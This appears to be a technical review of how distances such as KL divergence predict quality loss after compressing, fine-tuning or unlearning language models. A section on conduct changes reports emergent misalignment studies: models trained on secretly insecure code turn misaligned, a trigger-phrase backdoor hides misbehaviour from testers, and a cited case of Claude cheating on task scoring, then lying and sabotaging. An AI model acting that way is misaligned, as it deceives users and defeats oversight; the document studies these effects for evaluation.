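Token agreement is all that matters in speculative decoding, where a small, fast model drafts tokens and a large one keeps those it agrees with. If the large model samples its tokens, the chance of keeping a draft token is exactly one minus the total variation between the two models' output distributions. This relationship isn't exact under greedy decoding, but total variation still predicted the share of kept tokens in a real serving system with mean errors of 1.1% to 2.4%. Predictions from KL, using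 conversion factors from other texts, had errors of up to 5.1% on maths and 18% to 22% on code.

### Whether a small distance means good quality

A distance can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. Many 4-bit formats, for example, require the rounding points to be symmetric about zero. If a group of weights runs from −0.8 to 1.2, the points must cover −1.2 to 1.2, so the steps are 20% wider and the variance of the rounding error is 44% higher. Helcig and colleagues needed 7.0 bits per weight to reach 99% overlap when the points were symmetric, but only 5.5 bits when they were fitted to the actual range. The choice made little difference to average benchmark scores.

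Qamar and colleagues compared two 4-bit formats with nearly the same memory use. One stores every layer with equal precision, while the other gives sensitive layers more bits. On MMLU questions, total variation separated the formats much more clearly than accuracy did:

| Model | 4-bit format | Change in accuracy (points) | Answer flips | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Mixed precision | +0.1 | 2.5% | 0.055 |
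| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Equal precision | 0.0 | 2.9% | 0.221 |
| Mistral-7B | Mixed precision | −0.7 | 3.5% | 0.015 |
| Mistral-7B | Equal precision | −1.6 | 6.1% | 0.030 |

Within each model, the format with the larger distance also flipped more answers. But Mistral-7B had more flips than LLaMA-3.1-8B despite much smaller distances. One likely reason is that Qamar and colleagues measured the distance only at the position immediately after each prompt, but scored accuracy on the complete answer options. Their accuracies are also weak evidence that the models' ability was stable, because the original models got only 32% and 34% of the four-option questions right, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

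Helcig and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of six models to find out how large a distance can be before quality suffers. They tested the models on reasoning, knowledge, maths, code and retrieval of facts from long texts. All six kept their accuracy as long as KL stayed below 0.01 nats. Beyond that, accuracy fell early in maths and code and late in retrieval.

For small losses, accuracy fell roughly linearly as KL rose, and Helcig and colleagues use this to set a KL limit for each model. Suppose a developer runs the full benchmarks on one 4-bit copy, which has a KL of 0.03 nats and keeps 97% of the original's score. Each 0.01 nats then lowers the score by about one percentage point, so a copy that should keep 99% needs a KL of no more than 0.01. The developer can search thousands of other copies by measuring only their KL, without running the benchmarks on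 each one.

Their own results show that the slope depends heavily on the model. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B with a KL of 0.017 lost 2.1% of its benchmark performance, while a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B with a KL of 0.024 lost only 0.1%. The linear relationship also holds only over a short range. A line drawn through the result for the smaller model's 4-bit copy predicts a loss of 6.1% for its 3-bit copy, which actually lost 4.0%. Helcig and colleagues advise against using 3-bit copies to set the slope.

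Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL can pick the best of many compressed copies that people might actually download. They collected 28 copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a model specialised in code, and ran them on benchmarks of coding, maths, instructions, tool use and knowledge. The table gives rank correlations between KL and the average score, where −1 would mean that a lower KL always goes with a better score:

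| Copies included | Qwen3.6 | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Clearly degraded | −0.80 | −0.94 |
| Close to the original | 0.00 | −0.24 (not significant) |

The strong overall correlation came from badly damaged copies, mostly at 2 or 3 bits. Among the copies a careful user would consider, KL did not reliably show which was better. Thirteen other versions of the measurement did no better, including perplexity, the share of unchanged top tokens, and measuring on longer texts or only on replies. Perplexity was also almost as good as KL at identifying the damaged copies, so what it misses matters less when the damage is severe.

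The result for the good copies needs some caution because the researchers drew the line between "close" and "degraded" at a KL below which the correlation was not significant, which makes the argument partly circular. They therefore repeated the analysis with all copies that kept at least 99% of the original's score, and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23. But these copies have nearly equal scores, so there is little variation for any metric to predict. With 16 to 22 copies per group, a correlation would also have to reach roughly 0.4 to 0.5 to be significant. The study therefore doesn't support ranking good copies by KL, but it can't rule out a weak relation.

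The correlation is missing because KL tracks how many answers flip, not whether they get better or worse. Among the copies close to the original, KL correlated with the number of flips at 0.94 for Qwen3.6 and 0.55 for Devstral, but its correlation with the share of improvements was not significant for either model. Dutta and colleagues likewise found a correlation of 0.98 between KL and answer flips on MMLU.

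Measuring KL on the benchmark prompts themselves didn't help. On a coding benchmark, KL was only 8% to 22% higher for programs that failed than for programs that passed. When exactly one of two copies solved a problem, it was the copy with the lower KL in only 42% to 49% of cases, which is no better than chance. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that code tolerates small changes because many different programs do the same job, whereas a small error in a calculation carries through to the result. Consistent with this, among the good Qwen3.6 copies, lower KL clearly went with better scores on only one benchmark, a set of illustrated maths problems that the model solved with step-by-step reasoning.

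Helcig and colleagues and Nikolić and colleagues disagree less than they seem to. A very small KL is a good sign that a compressed model has kept its accuracy, and a large one is a warning. Between those extremes, differences in KL are a poor basis for choosing a model. For example, of the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.3-70B, the one with the higher KL (0.024 against 0.015) also had the higher average score, though the difference in scores could easily be due to chance. A KL of 0.01 is not a general limit either. At least one copy of Qwen3.6 kept 99% of its score with a KL of 0.094, although that KL was computed on different text and by a different method.

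Felicio reports the sharpest counterexample, in which two pruning methods gave Gemma-3-4B the same KL of 0.10 nats on maths problems and nearly the same share of token flips. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8. This is a single case at a fairly large distance, but it rules out any fixed conversion from distance to accuracy. It also limits what the noise experiment can show, because random noise and magnitude pruning may change the same number of tokens but do very different damage.

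When a compressed model stays close to the original, the tokens that change are often harmless. Helcig and colleagues checked a copy of Qwen3-8B with an average of 5.7 bits per weight and 99% overlap with the original. Across 6,531 tokens of the original's replies to 15 prompts, the top token differed in 1.9% of cases, and all the differences were minor, such as synonyms and punctuation. That rate is about twice what the overlap suggests, but the overlap was measured on different texts. Fifteen prompts are also too few to rule out rare factual errors.

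### Errors in the computation

A published distance can be wrong or misleading because of how it was computed. Reversing the direction of KL changes the result. In the example, KL is 0.040 nats from original to modified and 0.047 in the other direction. When the modified model gives Friday a probability near zero, the values are 0.60 and 0.10 respectively. Compression studies usually take the original model as the reference, which makes KL large when the modified model gives very low probability to a word the original would probably have produced. Any report should state which direction it uses.

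Truncating the vocabulary saves space but can distort KL. Suppose the original model gives three words probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the copy gives them 0.65, 0.32 and 0.03, and the evaluator adds up only the first two terms. The result is −0.067 nats, although the true value is 0.053. Helcig and colleagues sum over the ten most probable tokens, which they consider accurate enough because language models put nearly all their probability there. Felicio keeps 64 tokens and combines all the others into one entry, which prevents negative values. KL over the full vocabulary is 0.3% higher than this estimate in the median case, but for one copy in twenty the difference is 11% or more.

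Nikolić and colleagues rescale the probabilities of each model's top tokens to sum to 1. If one of the original's top tokens is missing from the copy's list, they assign it a log-probability of −10 in the copy. A missing token with 5% probability in the original then adds 0.05 × (ln 0.05 + 10) = 0.35 nats at that position, even if it falls just below the copy's cut-off. Distances calculated with different truncation rules therefore aren't interchangeable, and the limit of 0.01 nats applies to the ten-token version.

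Some token flips result from ties between logits. BF16 logits can take only widely spaced values, and Felicio found that the two leading tokens were exactly tied at 0.15% to 6.2% of positions, depending on the model and text. The software breaks these ties by an arbitrary rule, and a tiny change can reverse the choice. When a copy is very close to the original, ties cause most of the flips. Computing the final layer's output in 32-bit precision removes the ties.

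KL is never negative, but users of PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, have reported negative values for years. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces these values to rounding. When two distributions are nearly identical, KL is the small remainder after larger positive and negative terms cancel, and the rounding errors in those terms can exceed it.

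This affects the best compressed models most. Yang and colleagues compared a small Qwen model with two 8-bit copies, using FP16, another 16-bit format. For the two copies, PyTorch's usual KL function returned negative values at 30% and 12% of tokens and understated the average by 19% and 4%. It returned exactly zero with a common averaging option. A second PyTorch function returned infinity at more than 97% of tokens, because about 38% of the probabilities were too small for FP16 and became zero.

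The standard advice is to replace negative values with zero, but this leaves errors in the positive values untouched and biases the average upwards. Repairing the function isn't enough either. With a repaired version, about 99% of tokens for one copy and 97% for the other were still off by 1% or more, because the probabilities had already lost accuracy before they reached it. The evaluator has to start from the logits and convert them to a more precise format before computing probabilities. It also helps to rewrite the sum so that nothing cancels between words:

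$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v \left[\,p(v)\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)} - p(v) + q(v)\right]$$

The added terms sum to zero over the vocabulary, so the total doesn't change, but now no word can contribute a negative amount. In the example, Monday contributes 0.009, Tuesday 0 and Friday 0.031.

These errors don't always change a decision. Yang and colleagues ranked a model's 28 layers by the KL that rounding each one to 8 bits caused. The usual function put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order but still identified the right layers to protect. However, even an exact calculation has a noise floor. Yang and colleagues ran an unaltered model twice, once reusing stored values from earlier tokens and once processing the whole text afresh. In BF16, the true KL between the two runs was 0.0011 nats, which is more than a tenth of 0.01 nats, the level below which Helcig and colleagues saw no loss of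 accuracy.

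## Fine-tuning: predicting lost abilities and changed dispositions

Developers who fine-tune a model, unlike those who compress one, want part of its behaviour to change. Someone who trains a chat model on chemistry questions expects its chemistry answers to change, but also needs to know whether it now writes worse code or helps with dangerous requests. Checking everything else takes a full evaluation suite. If a distance between the original and fine-tuned models, measured only on the chemistry questions, could predict the damage elsewhere, developers could check for it with far less computation.

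Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, claim that it can, at least for forgetting. Their predictor is the KL divergence from the original model to the modified one, averaged over prompts from the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\left[D_{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x))\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is the new task, $x$ is a prompt from it, and $\pi_0$ and $\pi$ are the output distributions of the original and the modified model. The developer already has these prompts, so the prediction needs no data on old abilities.

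### The case for KL

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry and tool use, in dozens of runs with different settings. Some runs used supervised fine-tuning, and others used reinforcement learning (GRPO) with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They measured forgetting as the fall in scores on six unrelated benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, instruction-following and coding. As the reinforcement learning runs improved at the new task, their benchmark scores hardly changed. The supervised runs also improved at the new task, but their benchmark scores fell, most sharply after training on maths.

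The search for a predictor needed far more runs than a language model allows, so the researchers built a toy version. A small network learned to label pictures of digits and pictures of clothes, then trained further on the digits alone, with the task of telling even from odd. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways, including by calling every even digit 0. Forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothes. With about 500 models per training method, a quadratic curve in KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and both kinds of training lay on the same curve. Other predictors did worse:

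| Predictor (toy task) | Share of variation in forgetting explained |
|---|---|
| KL, original to modified | 96% |
| KL, modified to original | 93% |
| Total variation | 80% |
| Change in the network's internal activations | 52–55% |
| Change in the weights, three measures | 34–58% |

In compressed models, total variation predicted token flips better than KL did. One likely reason the ranking differs after fine-tuning is that training can push a probability much closer to zero than rounding usually does, and KL keeps growing as the probability shrinks, while total variation barely changes.

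In the language models, the same kind of curve explained 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the rest to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy, and point out that the curve's errors average zero. But that is true of any least-squares curve with a constant term, so it doesn't rule out a second cause.

A test in the toy setting gives better evidence that KL matters in itself. For each picture, the researchers found the correct labels closest to the original network's output and used them for supervised fine-tuning. These networks forgot even less than those trained with reinforcement learning. In another test, networks fine-tuned on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning forgot no more than that network had. Forgetting therefore seems to depend more on what the model learns to output than on the training algorithm.

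### Why reinforcement learning stays close

Reinforcement learning is usually on-policy, which means that the model trains on replies that its current version has just written. Suppose the original model answers a chemistry question in one of three ways:

| Answer | Original | After reinforcement learning | After fine-tuning on bare formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct, with an explanation | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
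| Correct, bare formula | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

Reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers. In the ideal case, it removes the wrong answer and keeps the correct ones in their original proportion of 4 to 1. The KL from the modified to the original model is then ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate its examples. If they are all bare formulas, the KL is ln 10, or 2.30 nats, although the model is just as accurate. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that removing the wrong answers and keeping the proportions of the correct ones gives the smallest KL, in this direction, of any fully accurate model. They also show that reinforcement learning converges to the closest correct solution, but under conditions that they acknowledge neural networks don't generally meet.

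To check that on-policy training was the reason for less forgetting, they compared four methods on chemistry. GRPO learns from the model's own correct and wrong answers, and a simpler variant learns only from its own correct ones. Supervised fine-tuning learns from fixed correct answers, and SimPO contrasts these with fixed wrong answers from another model. Both on-policy methods forgot less and had a smaller KL at the same accuracy, so learning from wrong answers wasn't the reason. CapTrack found that DPO did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning, even though DPO usually learns from fixed replies too. Unlike SimPO, DPO keeps the original model as a reference point, which limits how far the fine-tuned copy moves from it.

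Fine-tuning a model on its own correct answers, collected before training, can still make it lose other abilities. In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 34.6 points on other tasks after such training on MMLU, compared with 0.3 points after GRPO. Two passes over a few saved replies probably teach the model those particular replies rather than the whole range of correct ones. Chen and colleagues saw little or no forgetting when they had two Qwen models write new replies at the start of each pass.

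Reinforcement learning can't keep a model close to its starting point if the new task is far from anything the model already does. In a simulation with simple bell curves, Chen and colleagues found that the model began to forget once they moved the target far enough away. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), a study of models that turn images and instructions into robot movements, found that on-policy training prevented forgetting only when combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA.

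### Where the prediction weakens

Chen and colleagues also tested the link between KL and forgetting directly. They trained two small models on instructions (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They estimated KL in the same direction as Shenfeld and colleagues, from 100 examples of the trained task. "Drop" is the average loss on other tasks, in points:

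| Trained task | Model | Own saved answers | A larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Llama-3.2-1B | KL 52.4, drop 6.9 | KL 61.1, drop 26.2 | KL 2.6, drop 1.6 |
| IFEval | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | KL 25.0, drop 3.0 | KL 47.8, drop 6.2 | KL 1.5, drop 0.6 |
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-1B | KL 39.3, drop 34.6 | KL 48.4, drop 28.9 | KL 4.1, drop 0.3 |
| MMLU | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | KL 3.0, drop 14.0 | KL 9.2, drop 11.9 | KL 0.4, drop 0.5 |
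| Countdown | Llama-3.2-1B | KL 796.7, drop 25.3 | KL 1,254.7, drop 24.2 | KL 70.6, drop −0.6 |
| Countdown | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | KL 896.1, drop 19.5 | KL 846.6, drop 29.5 | KL 34.9, drop 0.9 |

Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and the drop is 0.52, so a linear fit explains only 27% of the variation. The correlation is stronger when each task is taken separately, at 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, though each of these figures is based on only six runs.

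Even these higher figures overstate how well KL predicts the drop, because they come partly from the gap between GRPO and the other runs. For each model and task, GRPO had both the smallest KL and the smallest drop. Between the two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the run with the larger KL had the larger drop in only two of six comparisons. Without the GRPO runs, the correlation for Countdown is slightly negative. KL could therefore be used to identify the runs that had done serious damage, but not to choose between two of them.

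A study of new knowledge produced less favourable results. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained chat models on documents instead of questions and answers. One collection, KUP, has 5,000 invented news reports that contradict what the models know, and the other, BioASQ, has 3,226 biomedical texts. Using six modified copies for each combination of model and collection, they correlated per-token KL on the training data with the loss of instruction-following and maths skills:

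| Model | Training documents | Instruction-following | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | News | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Biomedical | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | News | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Biomedical | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative correlation means that copies further from the original had forgotten less. That would be a serious problem for KL if it were reliable, but with six copies a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. The 95% confidence interval for −0.55 runs from about −0.94 to +0.47, and the one for +0.51 from −0.51 to +0.93. The study therefore gives no support for KL as a predictor on documents, but the change of sign could be chance. Padmanabhan and colleagues warn about the small samples.

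Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared GRPO with an evolution strategy, which doesn't calculate gradients. The strategy makes 30 variants of the model by adding random noise to all the weights, tests them, and shifts the model towards those that score best. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with each method and used HellaSwag to measure forgetting. Under the evolution strategy, KL rose throughout training and HellaSwag accuracy ended about 10% below its best value. Much of that drop came after the model had stopped improving at Countdown. Under GRPO, accuracy stayed stable regardless of the KL.

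GRPO caused hardly any forgetting, so the missing correlation there doesn't by itself show that KL fails as a predictor. The comparison between methods is a bigger problem for the claim that a single curve relates KL to forgetting. Abdi and colleagues report that GRPO stayed stable over a broader range of KL than the evolution strategy, which suggests that the same KL can come with different amounts of forgetting. But they measured forgetting in one small model on one old task, and they report no correlation coefficients.

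### What could reconcile the results

KL on the new task combines the change the developer wanted with changes that weren't needed. In the chemistry example, suppose each trained model still gives the wrong answer 1% of the time (with zero, KL from original to modified would be infinite). This KL is 1.61 nats after reinforcement learning and 3.20 after fine-tuning on bare formulas, which leaves explanations at 1% too. Any method that raises accuracy from 50% to 99% produces a KL of at least 1.61 nats. The other 1.59 come from the needless switch to bare formulas.

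Tasks differ in how much change they require, so KL isn't comparable between them. In the data from Chen and colleagues, Llama had a KL of 70.6 after GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing on other tasks. After fine-tuning on a larger model's answers to IFEval, it had a smaller KL of 61.1 but lost 26.2 points on other tasks. Values this large are almost certainly sums over whole replies, so tasks with long replies may also produce a larger KL.

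The choice of text matters for the same reason. Shenfeld and colleagues compared outputs on task prompts, while Padmanabhan and colleagues compared predictions on the training documents. A model that has learned the names and facts in a medical article will predict them with more confidence. This raises the KL on that article but does not show that the model's maths has got worse.

The range of models is a more likely explanation than the direction of KL. The toy experiment included everything from untouched to badly damaged networks, while the biomedical texts generally caused less forgetting than the news reports. When the range is narrower, noise accounts for more of the variation. Nikolić and colleagues found the same pattern in compressed models, where KL could be used to identify the ruined copies but not to rank the good ones. The direction of KL probably isn't the explanation because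 both directions predicted forgetting almost equally well in the toy task, so reversing it would be unlikely to turn a strong positive correlation into a negative one.

If a larger KL causes forgetting, then penalising KL during training should prevent it. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that even a light penalty substantially reduced forgetting in LoRA fine-tuning. The best results came from combining a penalty with replay, which mixes data similar to the earlier training data into the new set. Padmanabhan and colleagues had mixed results. After training on news, Qwen-2.5-3B scored 70.0% on IFEval with a penalty and 64.4% without it, but Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.9% with a penalty and 68.1% without it. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty from GRPO usually made little difference. Limiting KL can therefore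 help, but a model that stays close to the original on the training text may still differ from it on other text.

*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measures how much fine-tuning degrades circuits, which are groups of attention heads that work together on a task. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, reinforcement learning preserved more of these circuits than supervised fine-tuning, though the model learned the new task more slowly. Differences in circuit damage might explain why copies with similar KL forget different amounts, but the evidence comes from one model and one kind of task.

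For now, KL on the new task is most useful for screening copies of one model fine-tuned on the same data. If a developer has 20 such copies with similar chemistry scores, it makes sense to compute KL for each, set aside those with much larger values than the rest, and run the full evaluation on a few of the others. It also makes sense to measure KL on a sample of ordinary user prompts, where the developer wanted no change. Shenfeld and colleagues avoid old tasks because nobody can list them all, but sampling doesn't require a complete list.

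A single KL value also can't show which ability has suffered. Padmanabhan and colleagues compared four chat models with their base versions, from before assistant training, and found that the skills that had improved most in that training were the ones that later fine-tuning damaged most. The correlations for the four models were 0.83, 0.98, 0.94 and 0.56. After training on news, for example, Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 80.7% to 65.8% on IFEval and from 49.9% to 24.5% on maths. Its score on MuSR, a reasoning test, had barely improved during assistant training, and it rose by one point after the news training.

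Each correlation covers only seven tests and depends largely on the three skills with large gains (instructions, maths and coding). MMLU-Pro also fell by 4.6 points, though assistant training had hardly raised it. Still, a developer with a limited budget can use the pattern to decide what to test first.

### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

Much of what assistant training adds is propensities, such as answering in a helpful tone or refusing dangerous requests, and these can disappear quickly. Chen and colleagues tested their models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's chat replies to GPT-4's. The original Llama-3.1-8B won 41.6% of comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning on Countdown number puzzles it won none, while after GRPO on the same puzzles it won 42.0%. The fine-tuned model probably hadn't lost all its knowledge. It may have answered every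 prompt as if it were a number puzzle, which would be just as unhelpful to users.

Some evidence suggests that KL can warn of such changes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) plots safety and helpfulness scores after fine-tuning against per-token KL, and both fall as KL grows. Most of its training runs stayed within a KL of 0.3, which is 30 times the level at which Helcig and colleagues began to see losses from added noise. A trend over such a wide range provides little evidence about small shifts in behaviour.

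The most worrying shifts occur far from the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserts security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, for instance praising the enslavement of humans by AI or giving dangerous advice. The original model gave no such answers. Because the researchers selected the questions, the 20% figure isn't an estimate of how often the model would give misaligned answers in everyday use.

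Their control experiments show that the insecure code alone didn't cause the broad misalignment. The misalignment didn't appear when the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a security class, so the model seems to have learned something from the deception. In another version, the training data contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase was present. The model then misbehaved only when it saw that phrase, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

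Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips, in models as small as half a billion parameters. Up to 40% of the replies were misaligned, but about 99% were coherent, so these models would have passed a check for garbled text. Capability tests could miss the problem too, because a model can give harmful advice and still answer exam questions correctly. Reinforcement learning can also cause misalignment. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, cite a case in which Anthropic's Claude learned to cheat on the scoring of coding tasks and went on to lie and sabotage.

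Shenfeld and colleagues studied lost abilities, so their results give no reason to expect that KL on coding prompts would predict this kind of change. Propensities have to be measured separately. Ciaperoni and colleagues define a behavioural shift as a change in such a measure larger than a preset threshold. In their invented example, a medical assistant tells users to seek immediate help in 85% of urgent cases. Fine-tuning raises this to 90%, and a new prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning then lowers it to 20%. With a threshold of 10 percentage points, only the second change counts as a shift.

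Their definition compares each version with the one before it, so five updates that each lower the rate by 8 points would never cross the threshold, although the total loss is 40 points. As with capability profiles, comparing every version with the original avoids this. A harder problem is that someone has to think of a behaviour before they can measure it, and few people would, for example, test a coding model for its views on enslaving humans.

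### How averages miss rare changes

Distances between output distributions don't require anyone to name a behaviour first, but an average distance can hide one that is rare. Suppose fine-tuning changes 0.1% of replies drastically, by 5 nats per token, and leaves the rest alone. If all replies have the same length, mean KL rises by

$$0.001 \times 5 = 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

That average is half the 0.01 nats below which Helcig and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy. A service that answers a million messages a day would send 1,000 drastically different replies daily, and the average would still look excellent.

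The direction of the KL divergence matters more for detecting new behaviours than for detecting forgetting. Suppose the original model begins a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million, and the modified model does so with a probability of 1%. KL from original to modified is only 0.010 nats, because it gives almost no weight to replies the original rarely produces. KL from modified to original is 0.082 nats, eight times as much. To estimate the second value, the developer samples replies from the modified model and scores them with both models. Scoring only the original's replies works well for finding lost behaviours but not new ones.

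Reading or grading replies runs into the same rarity. If a behaviour occurs in a share $r$ of replies, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ independent replies is

$$1 - (1 - r)^n$$

A behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 replies has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 replies. If it appears in none of them, its rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, but not necessarily zero.

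The 3,000 replies have to be to different prompts if the behaviour depends on the prompt. If a behaviour occurs at random in one out of a thousand replies to any question, 3,000 replies to a single question would be enough. Other behaviours, such as those with a trigger phrase, always occur on a few prompts and never on the rest, so sampling the same prompts repeatedly gives no new information.

Showing that a rare behaviour has become more common takes many more replies. Detecting a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, with the usual 5% significance and 80% power, requires about 23,500 replies from each model. If an automatic grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, it will raise about 30 false alarms in a set of 3,000 replies that contains 3 real cases, so a person has to check whatever it flags.

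### Finding rare changes

Targeted prompts are the most efficient remedy when the developer can guess where a problem would occur. Suppose 1% of users describe a medical emergency, and the modified model fails to recommend urgent help in 10% of those cases but behaves normally otherwise. The failure rate among ordinary prompts is then 1 in 1,000, so the developer needs about 3,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing a failure, compared with 29 prompts that describe emergencies. The developer can then multiply the 10% failure rate by the 1% share of users to get the overall rate.

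This saving depends on guessing correctly where behaviour will change. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on insecure code also leads it to give harmful answers to prompts that have nothing to do with code. A test set should therefore include prompts about serious risks unrelated to the training data, as well as a random sample of real traffic.

Per-prompt maxima help when the developer has no good guess about what changed. The developer computes the distance separately for each prompt, sorts the prompts by distance, and reads both models' replies to the top 50 or so. In the example with 3,000 prompts and a change affecting 0.1% of them, about three prompts would have a distance of 5 nats per token. They would appear at the top of the list, though they barely change the average.

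Averaging over the tokens in a reply can also hide a change. Suppose the models differ at one position in a 200-token reply, where the original model generated "call" (an ambulance) and the modified model gives "wait" a higher probability. A KL of 4 nats at that position adds only 0.02 to the reply's average. Under teacher forcing, the later tokens may show little difference, because both models continue from the same word. Sorting replies by their largest single-token distance as well helps to find such changes. Many of the top-ranked tokens will be harmless synonyms, so someone still has to read them.

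The largest value in a set also grows with the size of the set, even when only noise is present. A fair noise floor is the largest distance between two runs of the original model on the same number of prompts. If the modified model's top values are no higher than that, noise could explain everything on the list.

Results by subgroup are less detailed than results for single prompts, but can reveal changes that the overall average hides. For example, a test set might have 3,000 prompts in 20 groups of 150, such as medical questions, legal questions and messages from teenagers. If appropriate replies fall from 90% to 60% in only one group, the overall rate drops by just 1.5 points. If 20% of verdicts change, counting both directions, the paired formula gives a smallest detectable change of about 2.3 points for the whole set, so the overall comparison would probably miss the fall. Within one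 group, the smallest detectable change is about 10 points, and still below 15 after correcting for 20 comparisons, so a 30-point fall is easy to detect.

However, subgroups of this size are too small to reveal a one-in-a-thousand behaviour, because finding nothing in 150 replies only rules out rates above about 2%. If one group matters much more than the others, such as people in an emergency, it should get more than an equal share of the prompts.

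## Unlearning: when outputs change more than the model does

Developers rarely know in advance where ordinary fine-tuning will cause side effects. In unlearning, they decide beforehand that the model should change on the forget set and not on the retain set. Checking this takes two measurements, because a model that produces only gibberish gets a perfect forgetting score and an untouched model gets a perfect retention score.

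An unlearned model should behave as if it had never seen the forget set, so the ideal reference is a model retrained without it. The retrained model still gets some questions about the forget set right through general knowledge or lucky guesses, so the largest possible change on that set would overshoot the goal. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions about a set of news articles, scored from 0 to 100. The original model scored 63.9 and the retrained one 33.1, so an unlearned model that scored 0 would be about as far from the retrained model's score as the original was.

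Retrained references are rare because retraining is the expense that unlearning is meant to avoid. If the model learned the material in its first, general training, the developer would have to repeat that training for every deletion request. For a broad subject such as bioweapons, nobody could even list all the documents to leave out. Some benchmarks avoid the problem by first teaching the model new material through fine-tuning. The reference then costs only one more fine-tuning run, without the forget set. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, combine the three most widely used benchmarks:

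- TOFU has 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each. In its usual version, the model has to forget a tenth of the authors.
- MUSE uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. It tests whether the model can still recite passages, answer questions about them, or reveal that it trained on them.
- WMDP has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It tests existing models on what they already know, so it has no retrained reference.

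### What the usual metrics show when a model only withholds the answer

Suppose a model has learned that the father of an invented author was a lighthouse keeper. After unlearning, it replies "I don't know" to questions about him, but the fact is still stored in its weights. The usual metrics would give mixed results:

| Metric | What it measures | Result for this model |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Probability of the correct answer, given the question | Low, as if the fact were gone |
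| Text overlap (ROUGE) | Wording that the reply shares with the correct answer | Low, as if the fact were gone |
| Truth ratio | Probability of the correct answer relative to a similar wrong one | Often still high |
| Extraction strength | How little of the answer the model needs before it can complete the rest | High if only the start of the reply has changed |
| Membership test | Whether forget-set texts are more familiar to the model than similar unseen texts | Depends on how familiar the texts still are |
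| Retained utility | Scores on the retain set and general benchmarks | Unchanged |

The truth ratio can reveal a suppressed fact because it compares the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer, and does not change if unlearning reduces both by the same factor. Suppose the original model gives the correct answer, "lighthouse keeper", a probability of 0.6 and the incorrect answer, "bus driver", 0.02. If unlearning makes both a hundred times less likely, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.6 to 0.006. The truth ratio is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.02) ≈ 0.97 before unlearning and 0.006/(0.006 + 0.0002) ≈ 0.97 after.

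Extraction strength is one minus the share of the answer that the model must be given before it can complete the rest. If the answer has 20 tokens and the model can complete it after being given the first 4, the score is 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, even if the model's usual reply is "I don't know" and its text overlap with the answer is close to zero. But a model that learned to avoid every word of the answer would get a low score, as would one that had forgotten it.

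Text overlap can also overstate what a model knows. A model that never learned the fact may still write "The author's father worked as a", and most of those words match the correct answer. Scores depend on the question's wording too. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which just rephrasing the questions raised some scores of "unlearned" models tenfold.

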